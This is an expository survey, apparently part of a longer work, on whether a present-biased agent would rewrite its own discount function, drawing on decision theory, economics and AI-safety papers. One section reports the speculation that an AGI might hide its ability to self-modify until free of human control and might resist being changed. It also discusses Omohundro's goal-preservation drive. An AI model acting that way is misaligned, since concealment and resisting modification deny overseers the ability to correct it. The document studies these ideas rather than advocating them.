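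The rewrite does not have to be perfect, because Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small differences between the weights of successive selves can cause only limited losses. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and none comes after step 100. If each self's weights differ from the previous self's by no more than 0.001 in total, today's self loses at most 0.2 compared with having its plan followed exactly. Rounding errors in a new discount function would therefore not bring back serious procrastination.

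### What the rewritten agent is like

A hyperbolic agent that fixes its discount weights to calendar dates grows more patient as time passes. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, its discount factor for one more day of delay rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and continues towards 1.

| Days since the rewrite | Discount factor for one more day | Reward tomorrow worth as much as 100 today |
|---|---|---|
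| 0 | 0.500 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 133 |
| 9 | 0.909 | 110 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 101 |

On each of these days, the agent would need 200 tomorrow to give up 100 today if it had not made the rewrite. The added patience comes from preferences the agent already had. On Monday, it cared almost equally about day 99 and day 100, and the rewrite makes it act on that attitude when day 99 arrives.

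abramdemski (2012) made this point years before Miller and Yampolskiy's paper, in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes how a hyperbolic agent with perfect self-control would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten out for the rest of its life. It also suggests why people might end up with a steady discount rate instead. Unlike an agent that can rewrite itself, people find it hard to impose ever-greater patience on their future selves, so they may resolve the conflict by accepting that they will always discount as steeply as they do now.

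The common claim is nearly right for a β–δ agent. Once the agent attaches its weights to dates, it still gives today extra weight, but from tomorrow on it discounts exponentially with factor δ, because the β–δ curve was already exponential after the first period.

With the rewrite, the successors in the savings model would choose to consume the share that today's self wants them to. The rewrite is therefore worth as much to today's self as binding them all, which is 12.5% of its wealth when β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95.

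A rewrite preserves the agent's current priorities even if they are strange. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. If it is naive, it waits forever for a growing reward. If at the first step it fixes its weights to particular dates, it collects a reward of 2/3 at the second step, as its first self wanted. It is then indifferent to everything afterward, because its first self gave no weight to any later step.

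The work-and-play agent has no single discount function, so it needs a schedule for each activity. A period of play on day t gets the value 0.5 × 0.5^t, and a period of work gets 0.3 × 0.9^t, with t now counted from the day of the rewrite. The first self already values play and work this way, so the agent carries out that self's plan to play once and then work forever, which is worth the full 3.20. The new schedules also steadily reduce the play subagent's influence, as a later section shows.

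### The argument from goal preservation

A well-known argument in AI safety, from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), seems to point the other way. Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, which assign values to outcomes, from modification, because a system's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions pursue the same goal. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the argument, listing goal protection among four sub-goals that Omohundro expected of efficient goal-directed systems.

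Omohundro allowed for exceptions, which Self-Aware Systems calls "rare and artificial". A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed. In these cases, as in the blackmail case, the system changes its goals because of what another agent will do. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the exception to an agent's own later selves. The exception would then be neither rare nor artificial for a present-biased agent, which has later selves to deal with at every date.

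A more direct reply is that preserving the goal is ambiguous for a present-biased agent. It could mean keeping the agent's formula, 1/(1+t), or keeping its ranking of outcomes on particular dates. An exponential discounter keeps both by doing nothing, but a hyperbolic one has to choose, because the same formula ranks Tuesday's 16 and Wednesday's 30 differently once Tuesday comes. Omohundro's reason for preserving a goal is that future versions will then help to achieve it. On Monday the agent prefers the 30, and only a version with a changed formula will wait for it, so his reasoning supports the rewrite.

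Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a version of the argument as a mathematical proof. Each time his agent acts, it also chooses the policy it will use next. He proves that the agent will always keep its current policy, and concludes that it will not modify its utility function or its temporal discounting. He assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, that the agent changes only for a strict improvement, and that it discounts by a constant factor γ at every step. His framework also allows other kinds of discounting, such as equal weight for everything up to a fixed number of steps ahead, but he uses a constant factor in the proof to keep the formulas simple.

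The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some point switching to another policy is strictly better than keeping the current one.
2. The other policy must then have the higher value after at least one of the observations that could come next.
3. The utility of that moment is the same under both policies, and γ multiplies everything that follows under both. Both cancel, so what the other policy does next must also be strictly better.
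4. But the current policy, by definition, already picks the best available action and successor at that point, so nothing can be strictly better.

The cancellation in step 3 relies on every reward's value changing by the same factor. For an exponential discounter, moving from Monday to Tuesday divides the value of every future reward by the same γ. For Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, the value of the 16 doubles from 8 to 16, while the value of the 30 rises by half, from 10 to 15. There is no common factor to cancel, and the agent, which preferred the 30 on Monday, prefers the 16 on Tuesday.

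Hibbard notes that his result agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such a machine can change its utility function only if the change is useful according to its current one. In the example, a present-biased Gödel machine could meet this condition by proving that 10 is more than 8.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

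In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined goal preservation in more detail. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any such modification at any time, and whether and how it modifies itself depends on how it evaluates the future.

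| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect of being able to self-modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its current policy | Makes itself value everything as highly as possible |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current policy | Is indifferent to modifications, so may harm itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will actually have | Makes only harmless changes |

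Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it change its utility function. A hedonistic agent uses the bug to give itself the maximum utility of 1 whatever happens, and then loses interest in chess. A realistic agent foresees that this change would make it play worse. Because it judges that outcome by its current utility function, which values winning, it does not use the bug.

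Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches. Unlike Hibbard's result, it does not require the agent to keep its current policy when another is equally good.

Of the three agents, only the realistic one would have a clear reason to rewrite its discounting. A hedonistic agent has an easier way to satisfy itself. An ignorant agent, like a naive one, expects to keep following its current policy, so it sees nothing to correct.

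The theorem also assumes exponential discounting. Everitt and colleagues define the value of a course of action as its immediate utility plus γ times the value of what follows, with the same γ at every step. The agents can change their policies or utility functions, but not γ.

They do not consider other kinds of discounting, so the following example is an inference from their definitions. Suppose that a realistic agent weights utility n steps away by 1/(1+n) instead of γ^n, and that each later self chooses afresh by its own preferences. The agent still judges the future by its current preferences and predicts its later choices correctly. On Monday, it sees that if it changes nothing, Tuesday's self will measure delays from Tuesday and take the 16, which is worth 8 to Monday's self. If it gives Tuesday's self the dated schedule, it will get the 30, which is worth 10 to Monday's self, so it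 modifies itself.

Such a change is harmless in the theorem's sense, because it makes Tuesday's self do what Monday's self most prefers. A realistic agent with present bias therefore still tries to make its later selves serve its current goals, but unlike an exponential agent, it can't achieve this by leaving itself unmodified.

The difference is easy to miss in the version of the model where the agent chooses its next policy directly. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so Monday's self can pass on its own best policy unchanged, and the agent will wait for the 30. This doesn't count as a modification in the model, but Tuesday's self follows Monday's policy without reconsidering it, so the agent already has what a rewrite or a complete precommitment would provide.

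Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, say in a footnote that Everitt and colleagues' results hold regardless of temporal discounting, because one can rescale utilities. This works for discount schedules that give each calendar date a fixed weight, provided the weights fall quickly enough. Utility in Everitt and colleagues' model can depend on the history so far, and therefore on the date, so halving the utility of everything on Wednesday has the same effect as halving Wednesday's weight. Rescaling cannot reproduce present bias, because Monday's self and Tuesday's self would need different utility functions. Tětek and colleagues assume exponential discounting in their own model.

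Their results also help separate present bias from plain impatience. They consider an agent that optimises perfectly but uses a discount factor that differs from the correct one. In the worst case, it loses the same amount of value whether or not it can modify itself, because it sees no reason to correct a factor that its own preferences endorse. An exponential agent with a factor of 0.5 would likewise stay impatient. The case for a rewrite depends on disagreement between selves and on the agent choosing its modifications well. Tětek and colleagues prove that if an agent makes even small errors in optimisation, its losses from self-modification can grow exponentially over time.

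## The case that the agent leaves its discounting alone

Even an agent that could rewrite itself without error might be right not to. It can plan around its later selves without a rewrite, so a rewrite is worthwhile only if its advantages over such planning outweigh its downsides.

### Putting off the rewrite

Designing and testing a new discount function takes effort now and pays off later, and present-biased agents tend to postpone such tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, model a task with a one-off cost and a benefit in every later period. Suppose that β is 0.6, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the rewrite costs 5, and each period of delay loses 1. Today's self counts the full 5 if it acts now, but only 0.6 of any cost or loss that comes later:

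| Periods of delay | Cost of the rewrite and the delay, as today's self counts it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.4 |

Today's self would most prefer to rewrite its discounting tomorrow. A naive agent expects tomorrow's self to have no present bias and to act at once, so it waits. The payoffs are the same the next day, so it waits again and never acts.

A sophisticated agent waits at most three periods. It prefers any delay of up to three periods to acting now, but would rather act now than wait four. Its selves therefore settle into a cycle in which every fourth one is prepared to act, because waiting would mean a delay of four periods. The first self prepared to act could be today's or any of the next three, depending on what the selves expect of each other. (O'Donoghue and Rabin set aside strategies that involve chance. In this example, each self could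 also act with a probability of 30%, which gives an average wait of 2.3 periods.)

A small error in self-knowledge can make this short delay endless. Suppose the agent believes that its later selves will have a β of 0.63 instead of 0.6. Those selves would tolerate a delay of two periods but not three, so today's self expects the rewrite to happen within three periods. It finds that acceptable and waits, and every later self reasons the same way. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, there is some task that the agent will put off forever. Partial naivety is a more realistic threat to a rewrite than full naivety, since a fully naive agent would see no need for one.

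Having a choice of rewrites can make matters worse. Suppose a quick patch takes 1 unit of effort and recovers 0.8 per day. By today's valuation, waiting a day would save 0.4 and lose 0.48, so even a partly naive agent would install the patch immediately. Now suppose there is also a thorough rewrite, which takes 5 units of effort and recovers 1 per day. If the agent can make only one of the two changes, it will prefer the thorough one for its long-run benefits, plan to make it soon, and end up making neither.

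The strength of this argument depends on how much effort the rewrite takes. By waiting one period, today's self saves (1 − β) times the effort and loses β times the benefit per period. With β = 0.6, the agent acts immediately if the effort is less than 1.5 times the benefit per period. Software could need little effort to change its discount function, and a dated schedule lets today's self keep the extra weight it gives to today, so the work is the only immediate sacrifice. An agent that can make a quick patch now and improve it later also avoids putting off the rewrite because it has too many options.

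### The value of flexibility

Binding can do harm when a later self will know something that today's self doesn't. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this in a savings problem. An agent will learn how much it needs to consume, measured by θ, and then divide its wealth between immediate consumption c and savings k. Before learning θ, the agent wants its later self to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the satisfaction from consumption and savings. The later self will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k).

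If others could verify θ, the agent could sign a contract specifying the right choice for each need. But only the later self observes θ, so all the earlier self can do is remove options. Amador and colleagues prove that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving, and that for many distributions of θ it consists only of that minimum. The agent could create this minimum by putting money into an illiquid asset.

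The minimum is there because a biased self with need θ chooses exactly as an unbiased self with need θ/β would. With β = 0.6, a biased self with a need of 0.9 makes the same choice as an unbiased self with a need of 1.5. If 1.5 is the greatest need that can occur, a biased self with a need above 0.9 will ask for more than any real need could justify. The earlier self gains nothing by letting such selves choose different amounts, so it holds them all to the same limit.

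Suppose that satisfaction is logarithmic and that θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows the share of wealth lost under each arrangement, compared with the choices the earlier self would make if it knew θ.

| Arrangement | Loss if β = 0.6 | Loss if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Fixed plan (save half) | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Best minimum level of saving | 1.0% | 0.4% |
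| Rewrite that removes the bias | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, a fixed plan harms the agent more than its present bias does, so the agent does better to leave its later self free to choose. The best minimum is also lower for this milder bias, at 44% of wealth instead of 48%.

Rewriting the discounting avoids the problem because the later self still observes its need and responds to it, but weighs it as the earlier self would. Amador and colleagues note that without temptation, full flexibility is best. A rewrite also doesn't have to prescribe a policy for every shock. Halac and Yared, who extend the model to governments facing persistent shocks, point out that fiscal constitutions cannot do so.

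However, the agent must be able to change its present bias, β, without changing its need, θ. It can't tell the two apart from its choices alone, because a need of 0.9 with present bias produces the same choices as a need of 1.5 without it. If the agent mistakes a real need for bias, the rewrite will suppress that need in every later self. This is a serious risk for a system that learned its preferences and doesn't store its discount function separately.

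### Reversals that come from beliefs

An agent can discount hyperbolically, or even reverse its plans, without conflict between its selves. In such cases, rewriting its discounting would not fix anything.

Peter Sozou proposed one such explanation in 1998. Suppose that a promised reward might disappear, with the same probability in every period, but the agent doesn't know that probability. If λ is the rate at which such rewards disappear, the reward survives for t periods with probability e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging over them gives

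∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt),

which is the hyperbolic discount function. The formula is a mixture of exponentials, like the one for a group of subagents, but here the weights are probabilities and change with the evidence.

If the reward is still there after m periods, the agent concludes that λ is probably low. Its weight on a reward t periods away becomes (1+km)/(1+km+kt). With k = 1, this is Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten discount function, 1/(1+t+m), multiplied by a factor that does not affect choices. Using the rewards from their example, the agent on Monday values 16 on Tuesday at 8 and 30 on Wednesday at 10. If both are still on offer on Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 20, so it still waits, without having rewritten its discount function.

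Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model cannot explain why people abandon their plans. They suggest that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can. In their example, a blackbird must choose which of two bushes to watch. The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen in five days, while the blackberries are worth 12.5 and should ripen in ten. Crows may eat the fruit first, at a rate of 10% a day, and each bush has an 8% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. At first the blackberries have the higher expected value, 7.2 against 6.8. If neither bush has ripened by the end of the fifth day, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries only 9.1, because much of the blackberries' chance of ripening early has gone. The bird gains by switching to the raspberries, so a commitment to the blackberries would have hurt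 it.

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) derives hyperbolic behaviour from an agent that is perfectly patient but forecasts badly. When the agent imagines how good a future reward will be, it gets the true value plus noise, and the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay t. If the agent expects rewards of this kind to be worth zero on average, its best estimate is the imagined value multiplied by 1/(1+αt), where α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period divided by the variance of the rewards themselves.

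With α = 1, the agent's average estimates of the 16 and the 30 are 8 and 10 on Monday, then 16 and 15 on Tuesday. These numbers produced the original preference reversal, but this agent would not want to bind itself to Monday's ranking. It expects Tuesday's estimates to be more accurate, so it wants Tuesday's self to use them. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that this could help explain why people buy so little commitment.

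In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), the agent's patience varies at random. It draws a new discount factor each period, makes a plan for each possible draw and follows it. Suppose that Tuesday's factor is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4. With 0.9, the 30 is worth 27 on Tuesday, so the agent waits, but with 0.4 it is worth only 12, so the agent takes the 16. If Monday's self had to commit to one reward, it would choose the 30, which is worth 19.5 on average, but leaving the choice open is worth (27 + 16)/2 = 21.5. An observer who saw only that the agent would commit to the 30 on Monday and took the 16 on Tuesday might wrongly infer a conflict between selves.

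Chatterjee and Garrett also allow the agent to overestimate its future patience. In the limiting case, where the agent is certain it will be patient but always turns out impatient, it behaves exactly like a naive present-biased agent. The two accounts still have different implications for the agent's welfare. If the agent is present-biased, lenders' contracts lead it to borrow too much and repay too late, but if its impatience is a genuine preference, the same contracts often make it consume too late.

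### Telling beliefs from present bias

The clearest sign of present bias is that an agent will pay to remove options from its later self when it expects no relevant news. None of the four belief-based or random agents would. But a naive present-biased agent wouldn't either, so failing to pay settles nothing, and other evidence has to separate the cases:

| Source of the apparent impatience | Does the agent reverse its plans? | What would reveal the source |
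|---|---|---|
| Unknown risk of losing the reward | No | It grows more patient as the reward survives |
| Uncertain arrival time | Yes, if the reward doesn't come early | Reversals stop if it knows the exact dates |
| Noisy forecasts | Yes, on average | Reversals fade as its forecasts improve |
| Random discount factor, correctly foreseen | Sometimes, in either direction | It predicts how often it will be impatient |
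| Present bias | Yes, towards the earlier reward | Reversals persist with full information |

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that forecasting affects how impatient a decision-maker appears. In a study by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but they showed very little discounting when the same choice took the form of foraging. People also chose more patiently in an experiment that made them wait an hour before dividing up a task. These findings show that poor forecasts cause some apparent impatience, but not that they cause all of it.

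Freeman proposes a test that doesn't need commitment devices. It is based on what happens when an agent gets an extra opportunity to complete a task and doesn't use it. In an example adapted from O'Donoghue and Rabin's earlier paper, a person with a β of 0.5 must give up one Saturday film to write a report, and the films get better each week.

- **Naive:** The person can write the report on the first Saturday, missing a film worth 3, or on the third, missing one worth 8. Since half of 8 is more than 3, they write it on the first. If they can also write it on the second Saturday, missing a film worth 5, they plan to do that, because half of 5 is less than 3. But on the second Saturday they prefer to wait again (4 against 5), so they finish on the third.
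- **Sophisticated:** The person can write the report on the first, second or fourth Saturday, missing a film worth 3, 5 or 20. They write it on the second. If they can also write it on the third, missing the film worth 8, they foresee that they would put it off from the second Saturday to the third. They therefore write it on the first.

The sophisticated person's response is the stronger evidence. A time-consistent agent that is unsure of its future costs might also wait because of an extra opportunity and then not use it. But it would have no reason to finish earlier, because an extra opportunity can never make waiting less attractive to such an agent.

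None of the belief-based explanations fits the work-and-play agent. It knows exactly what work and play are worth and when it will receive them, and its subagents' discount factors never change, so more information would not remove its reversals. When a system's workings are less clear, these explanations are a good reason to test it before rewriting its discounting.

Dasgupta and Maskin think that evolution may have given animals impatient urges that suit typical uncertainty about timing, and that these urges persist when the timing is known. The animal is then truly inconsistent, and pigeons in experiments have learned to commit themselves. So even if impatience began as a sensible response to uncertainty, an agent may have reason to correct it where that uncertainty is absent.

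### When inconsistency costs little

An agent might also leave a mild bias alone because correcting it would gain too little. Lattimore and Hutter's limit on the losses from inconsistency makes this precise. It covers an agent that follows whatever plan looks best at each step, without predicting its later selves. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights that selves j and k give to all the dates from the later self's own step onwards. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the first self loses at most

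ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t),

compared with having its own plan followed. Here t is a step late enough that the rewards from then on add at most ε to the value of that plan.

For a β–δ agent, the formula becomes simple if we rescale each self's weights, which doesn't affect its choices, until two successive selves disagree only about the later self's present. Adding up these disagreements over an endless future gives a maximum loss of (1 − β)δ/(1 − δ). The most that the first self could ever get, with a reward of 1 at every step, is 1 + βδ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, the results are:

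| β | Maximum loss | Highest possible value | Loss as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 19.8 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19.1 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 18.1 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 7.60 | 12.4 | 61% |

If β is 0.99, removing the bias can never gain the agent more than about a fifth of the best reward available in a single period. If the agent would lose more reward than that by rewriting its discounting, it should leave its discounting alone. At β = 0.6, the upper bound is too high to justify inaction, though the actual loss from the bias may be far below it.

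Small differences between successive selves can also add up. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent whose selves ignore their own step and give equal weight to every later step up to a deadline. At each step, the agent can start collecting a steady reward or wait one step for a slightly better one. Waiting gives up only the current step's reward, which the current self ignores, so the agent waits until almost no time is left. With 100 steps and a weight of 0.01 on each, the weights of any two successive selves differ by only 0.01, yet the first self loses nearly all the reward it could have had.

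The percentages in the table can also mislead when the environment offers much less than the maximum reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of −200 once and then 1 in every later period, with β = 0.99 and δ very close to 1. For today's self, waiting one period reduces the loss by about 2 and gives up only 0.99 of benefit, so a naive agent never does the task, however large the total benefit. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in their earlier paper that when losses come before benefits, a small bias can do severe harm to naive people but not to sophisticated ones. Leaving its discounting alone is therefore safest for an agent that has only a mild bias, knows it, and faces few tasks of this kind.

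### Inability, reluctance and other obstacles

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite its discounting, at least at first. For example, it may have other ways to bind its later selves, or it may be unable to make the change, perhaps because its creators prevented it from altering its utility function. They might do this to protect goals they believed they had aligned with human needs, but it would also preserve the present bias.

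An AGI that could rewrite itself might also wait until it was free of human control, to avoid revealing that it could depart from its creators' purposes. Or it might have more urgent work to do. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, where even a few nanoseconds of delay would put some of them permanently out of reach. These are reasons to postpone a rewrite only until the AGI is free of human control or has finished the urgent work.

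Relativity also complicates a dated schedule, though an agent that stays on Earth can ignore this. The schedule needs a measure of elapsed time, but clocks run at different rates for agents that move very fast or pass near a black hole. If an AGI sent a copy of itself to another solar system and back, less time might have passed for the copy, so the two would weigh the future differently. A later self that disliked the schedule could even travel to change how much time had passed for it.

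The last obstacle is that the agent may be reluctant to change itself. An AGI may dislike being changed, and this dislike, added to the other drawbacks of a rewrite, could outweigh the benefits. The unwanted preference may also be tied to something the AGI values. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to a person who most wants to marry someone extremely charitable but dislikes how such people neglect their families for strangers. Removing the dislike would make the marriage easier, but the person would have to stop minding neglect by someone they love, and might feel that this changed too much of who they are. Similarly, an AGI with several goals may be unable to remove the conflicts between them without abandoning some. The work-and-play agent's bias comes from a conflict of this kind, so rewriting its discounting also affects how much each goal counts.

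## Which discount rate governs after a rewrite

If today's self fixes its discount weights to calendar dates, the rewritten agent will follow today's plan. In a composite agent, this also makes each subagent's influence change over time, so no single discount rate governs. The impatient subagent has most of its influence in the first few periods, and the most patient one eventually decides almost everything.

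### How the weights must change

Suppose that the whole values a plan at date τ by adding up its subagents' values, and gives subagent i a weight wᵢ(τ) that may depend on the date. Subagent i discounts exponentially with factor δᵢ, and at least two subagents with different factors always have some weight. Millner and Heal prove that the whole is time-consistent if and only if each wᵢ(τ) is proportional to

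wᵢ(0) × δᵢ^τ,

which is the subagent's starting weight times its discount factor raised to the date. The proof compares the whole's rankings on two successive dates:

1. Take two plans with the same reward at date τ and different rewards afterwards. The shared reward adds the same amount to both plans, so it cancels.
2. Let Vᵢ be the value that subagent i will put on the rest of a plan at date τ + 1. At date τ, it discounts this to δᵢVᵢ, so the whole ranks the plans by the sum of wᵢ(τ)δᵢVᵢ.
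3. At date τ + 1, the whole ranks what is left of the plans by the sum of wᵢ(τ+1)Vᵢ.
4. The two sums must rank every pair of plans in the same way. Some changes to a plan affect one subagent's value and leave another's alone, so the rankings can agree only if the weights in the two sums are in the same proportions. Each wᵢ(τ+1) must therefore be proportional to wᵢ(τ)δᵢ.
5. Applying this from date 0 onwards multiplies each starting weight by δᵢ once per period, which gives the formula. Conversely, weights that follow the formula make the two sums proportional, so the rankings agree.

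With factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and equal starting weights, the weights change as follows, scaled to add up to 1. The last column applies if the subagents share all rewards.

| Date | Patient subagent's weight | Impatient subagent's weight | Whole's discount factor for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

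The first three rows match the figures given earlier for delays of 0, 1 and 2 periods. The rewrite makes the agent use each row when its period arrives, instead of starting again from the first row every period.

The change is faster when the discount factors are further apart. Here the patient subagent's weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per period relative to the impatient subagent's. If the factors were 0.95 and 0.94, the patient subagent would need about 278 periods, instead of five, to reach 95% of the weight.

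A hyperbolic agent behaves like a group of subagents with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the formula, the group's average factor at date τ is (τ+1)/(τ+2), or 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent has these same factors after its rewrite. They keep rising towards 1 because the group has no most patient member.

Millner and Heal also show that the same behaviour can be described with weights that never change. In this description, each subagent's value is always discounted back to date 0, so play at date 5 keeps the small value that the play subagent gave it at the start.

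### The early and late periods

The work-and-play agent still plays at date 0, when play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. At date 1, the weights before scaling are 0.5 for the impatient play subagent and 0.9 for the patient work subagent, so work wins by 0.27 to 0.25. The agent works from then on. By date 5, play is worth only 0.016 and work 0.177.

A larger starting weight for the play subagent delays this change but cannot prevent it. If that weight is 10 times the work subagent's, the agent plays for five periods and then works forever. At 100 times it plays for nine periods, and at 1,000 times it plays for 13.

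The impatient play subagent can still win later if enough is at stake. At date 5, one chance to play would have to be worth more than 5.7 to it, instead of the usual 0.5, to outweigh a period of work. At date 20, that chance would have to be worth more than about 38,000.

A β–δ agent makes the change all at once. With β = 0.7, its wholly myopic subagent has 30% of the weight on the day of the rewrite and none from the next day on, because multiplying by a discount factor of 0 removes all its weight. It can never regain any, since each later weight is a multiple of the one before. (Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, remark that no mixture of exponentials gives a β–δ curve. That is true if every factor must be above 0.)

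Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, consider a society with one patient and one wholly myopic member. A consistent plan that respects both members' preferences gives the myopic one resources on the first day and nothing afterwards, which they find troubling. The planner can allow for this by giving that member more on the first day, the only day it cares about at that point. They still doubt that a planner could keep to the plan on the second day, when that member has nothing.

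### When subagents consume separately

Subagents may also divide a resource among themselves. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá 2018) models a group whose members save together but consume separately. If the group divides consumption efficiently, so that no member could gain without another losing, the weights follow the same formula. The group's discount factor is again the weighted average of its members' factors.

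If satisfaction is logarithmic, each member's share of consumption equals its weight. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient member consumes half the total at date 0, 95% at date 5 and 99.7% at date 10. The shares change more slowly if members care more about steady consumption. In Alcalá's formula, each share is proportional to the member's weight raised to the power 1/γ, where γ measures this preference and equals 1 in the logarithmic case. With γ = 2, the patient member's share is 81% at date 5 and 95% at date 10.

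Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would end up with everything. Hayashi and Lombardi report that Robert Becker and Truman Bewley later proved this for competitive markets, where the wealth and consumption of all other households shrink towards zero. The same holds for any efficient division, whatever each household owns at the start. In Alcalá's model this happens only in the limit, so a member with any starting weight still consumes something at every date.

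Several conditions can block this result or soften it:

- **A minimum level of consumption.** If every member needs some minimum, the impatient ones end up with that minimum.
- **Wages.** In a version that Alcalá, Tohmé and Dabús (2016), in *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences*, describe, the most patient member ends up owning all the capital and the others live on their wages. This protects them only if they cannot sell those wages in advance.
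- **Patience that rises with consumption.** In Alcalá and colleagues' own model, members become more patient as they consume more, and each takes the other's saving into account. Both keep some capital.
- **Market power.** Gerhard Sorger found that all members keep some capital if they realise that their own saving affects the return on it.
- **Temptation.** Jean-Pierre Drugeon and Bertrand Wigniolle added a cost of resisting temptation. The most patient member may then even consume less than the others, if the others are tempted little enough.

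Most of these conditions depend on members earning or saving for themselves. A composite agent that makes one decision for all its subagents would need to build in a minimum.

There is some evidence that real households shift weight towards their patient members. In 2014, Abi Adams and colleagues tested several models on household spending data. They strongly rejected a model with fixed weights and one shared discount factor, but found considerable support for a model in which the weights change according to the formula. They took this as a sign that differences in patience make households inconsistent, but Millner and Heal point out that a household with such weights is consistent and only lacks time invariance.

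### Rules that give one constant rate

An agent that keeps a constant discount rate has to give up something other than time invariance. It could make one subagent a dictator and adopt that subagent's rate. In the work-and-play example, the agent would then either play forever or work forever. The composite agent today values both plans less than playing once and then working.

The impossibility theorems leave only dictators because they require the whole to accept every change that all subagents want. Several authors weaken this requirement. Hayashi and Lombardi require the whole to accept a change only if it is better for every subagent under every subagent's discount factor. The whole must still adopt one subagent's discount factor, but it can take everyone's tastes into account. If it must also treat subagents alike and respond smoothly to changes in their views, it has to choose the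 factor by a generalised median rule. This family of rules includes choosing the highest, the lowest or the middle factor.

In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) require a planner to favor a change when every individual in every generation prefers it. In a composite agent, these individuals are the subagents at each date. The planner can then discount exponentially without ignoring anyone, but only if it is patient enough. If everyone has the same tastes and the horizon is finite but long, the planner's discount factor must be above that of the least patient individual. If tastes differ, as when one subagent prefers work and another prefers play, it must generally be above that of the most patient.

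A discount rate that respects all the selves is more patient than any subagent's. Suppose the whole discounts both work and play by a factor of 0.95, and that this factor is the sum of what successive selves contribute. Today's work subagent gives tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9, so tomorrow's work subagent has to supply the other 0.05. For play, today's subagent supplies 0.5 and tomorrow's supplies 0.45. If the whole instead used a factor of 0.8, which lies between the two subagents' factors, tomorrow's work subagent would have to count negatively, at −0.1. The whole would then reject some changes that every subagent wants at every date.

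Another approach requires agreement only about single rewards on single dates. Chambers and colleagues prove that the whole must then use a geometric mean of the subagents' discount functions, provided that it never reverses a plan and its ranking of two dates depends only on how the subagents weigh those dates. With equal weights, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 give √0.45, or about 0.67. A whole that discounts this way can still reject a change to a stream of rewards that both subagents want. For example, it values the change used earlier to illustrate Jackson and Yariv's proof at about −1.9.

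*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) considers a single reward that arrives at a random time. Each subagent works out which certain date would be just as good, and the whole takes a weighted average of these dates. Suppose the reward is equally likely to arrive immediately or after ten periods, and two subagents have equal weight. The subagent with discount factor 0.9 values this as much as a certain reward after 3.7 periods, and the one with factor 0.5 as much as a certain reward after 1.0 periods, so the whole treats it as a reward due after 2.4 periods. The whole discounts certain dates at a constant rate r, where 1/r is the weighted average of 1/rᵢ and each rᵢ is the negative logarithm of a subagent's discount factor. In this example, the whole's discount factor is about 0.83.

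Mu and colleagues prove that every method of ranking such rewards that is stationary and respects unanimity works like this. The drawback is that the composite agent no longer maximises expected discounted value. If it must also do that, one part has to dictate the ranking.

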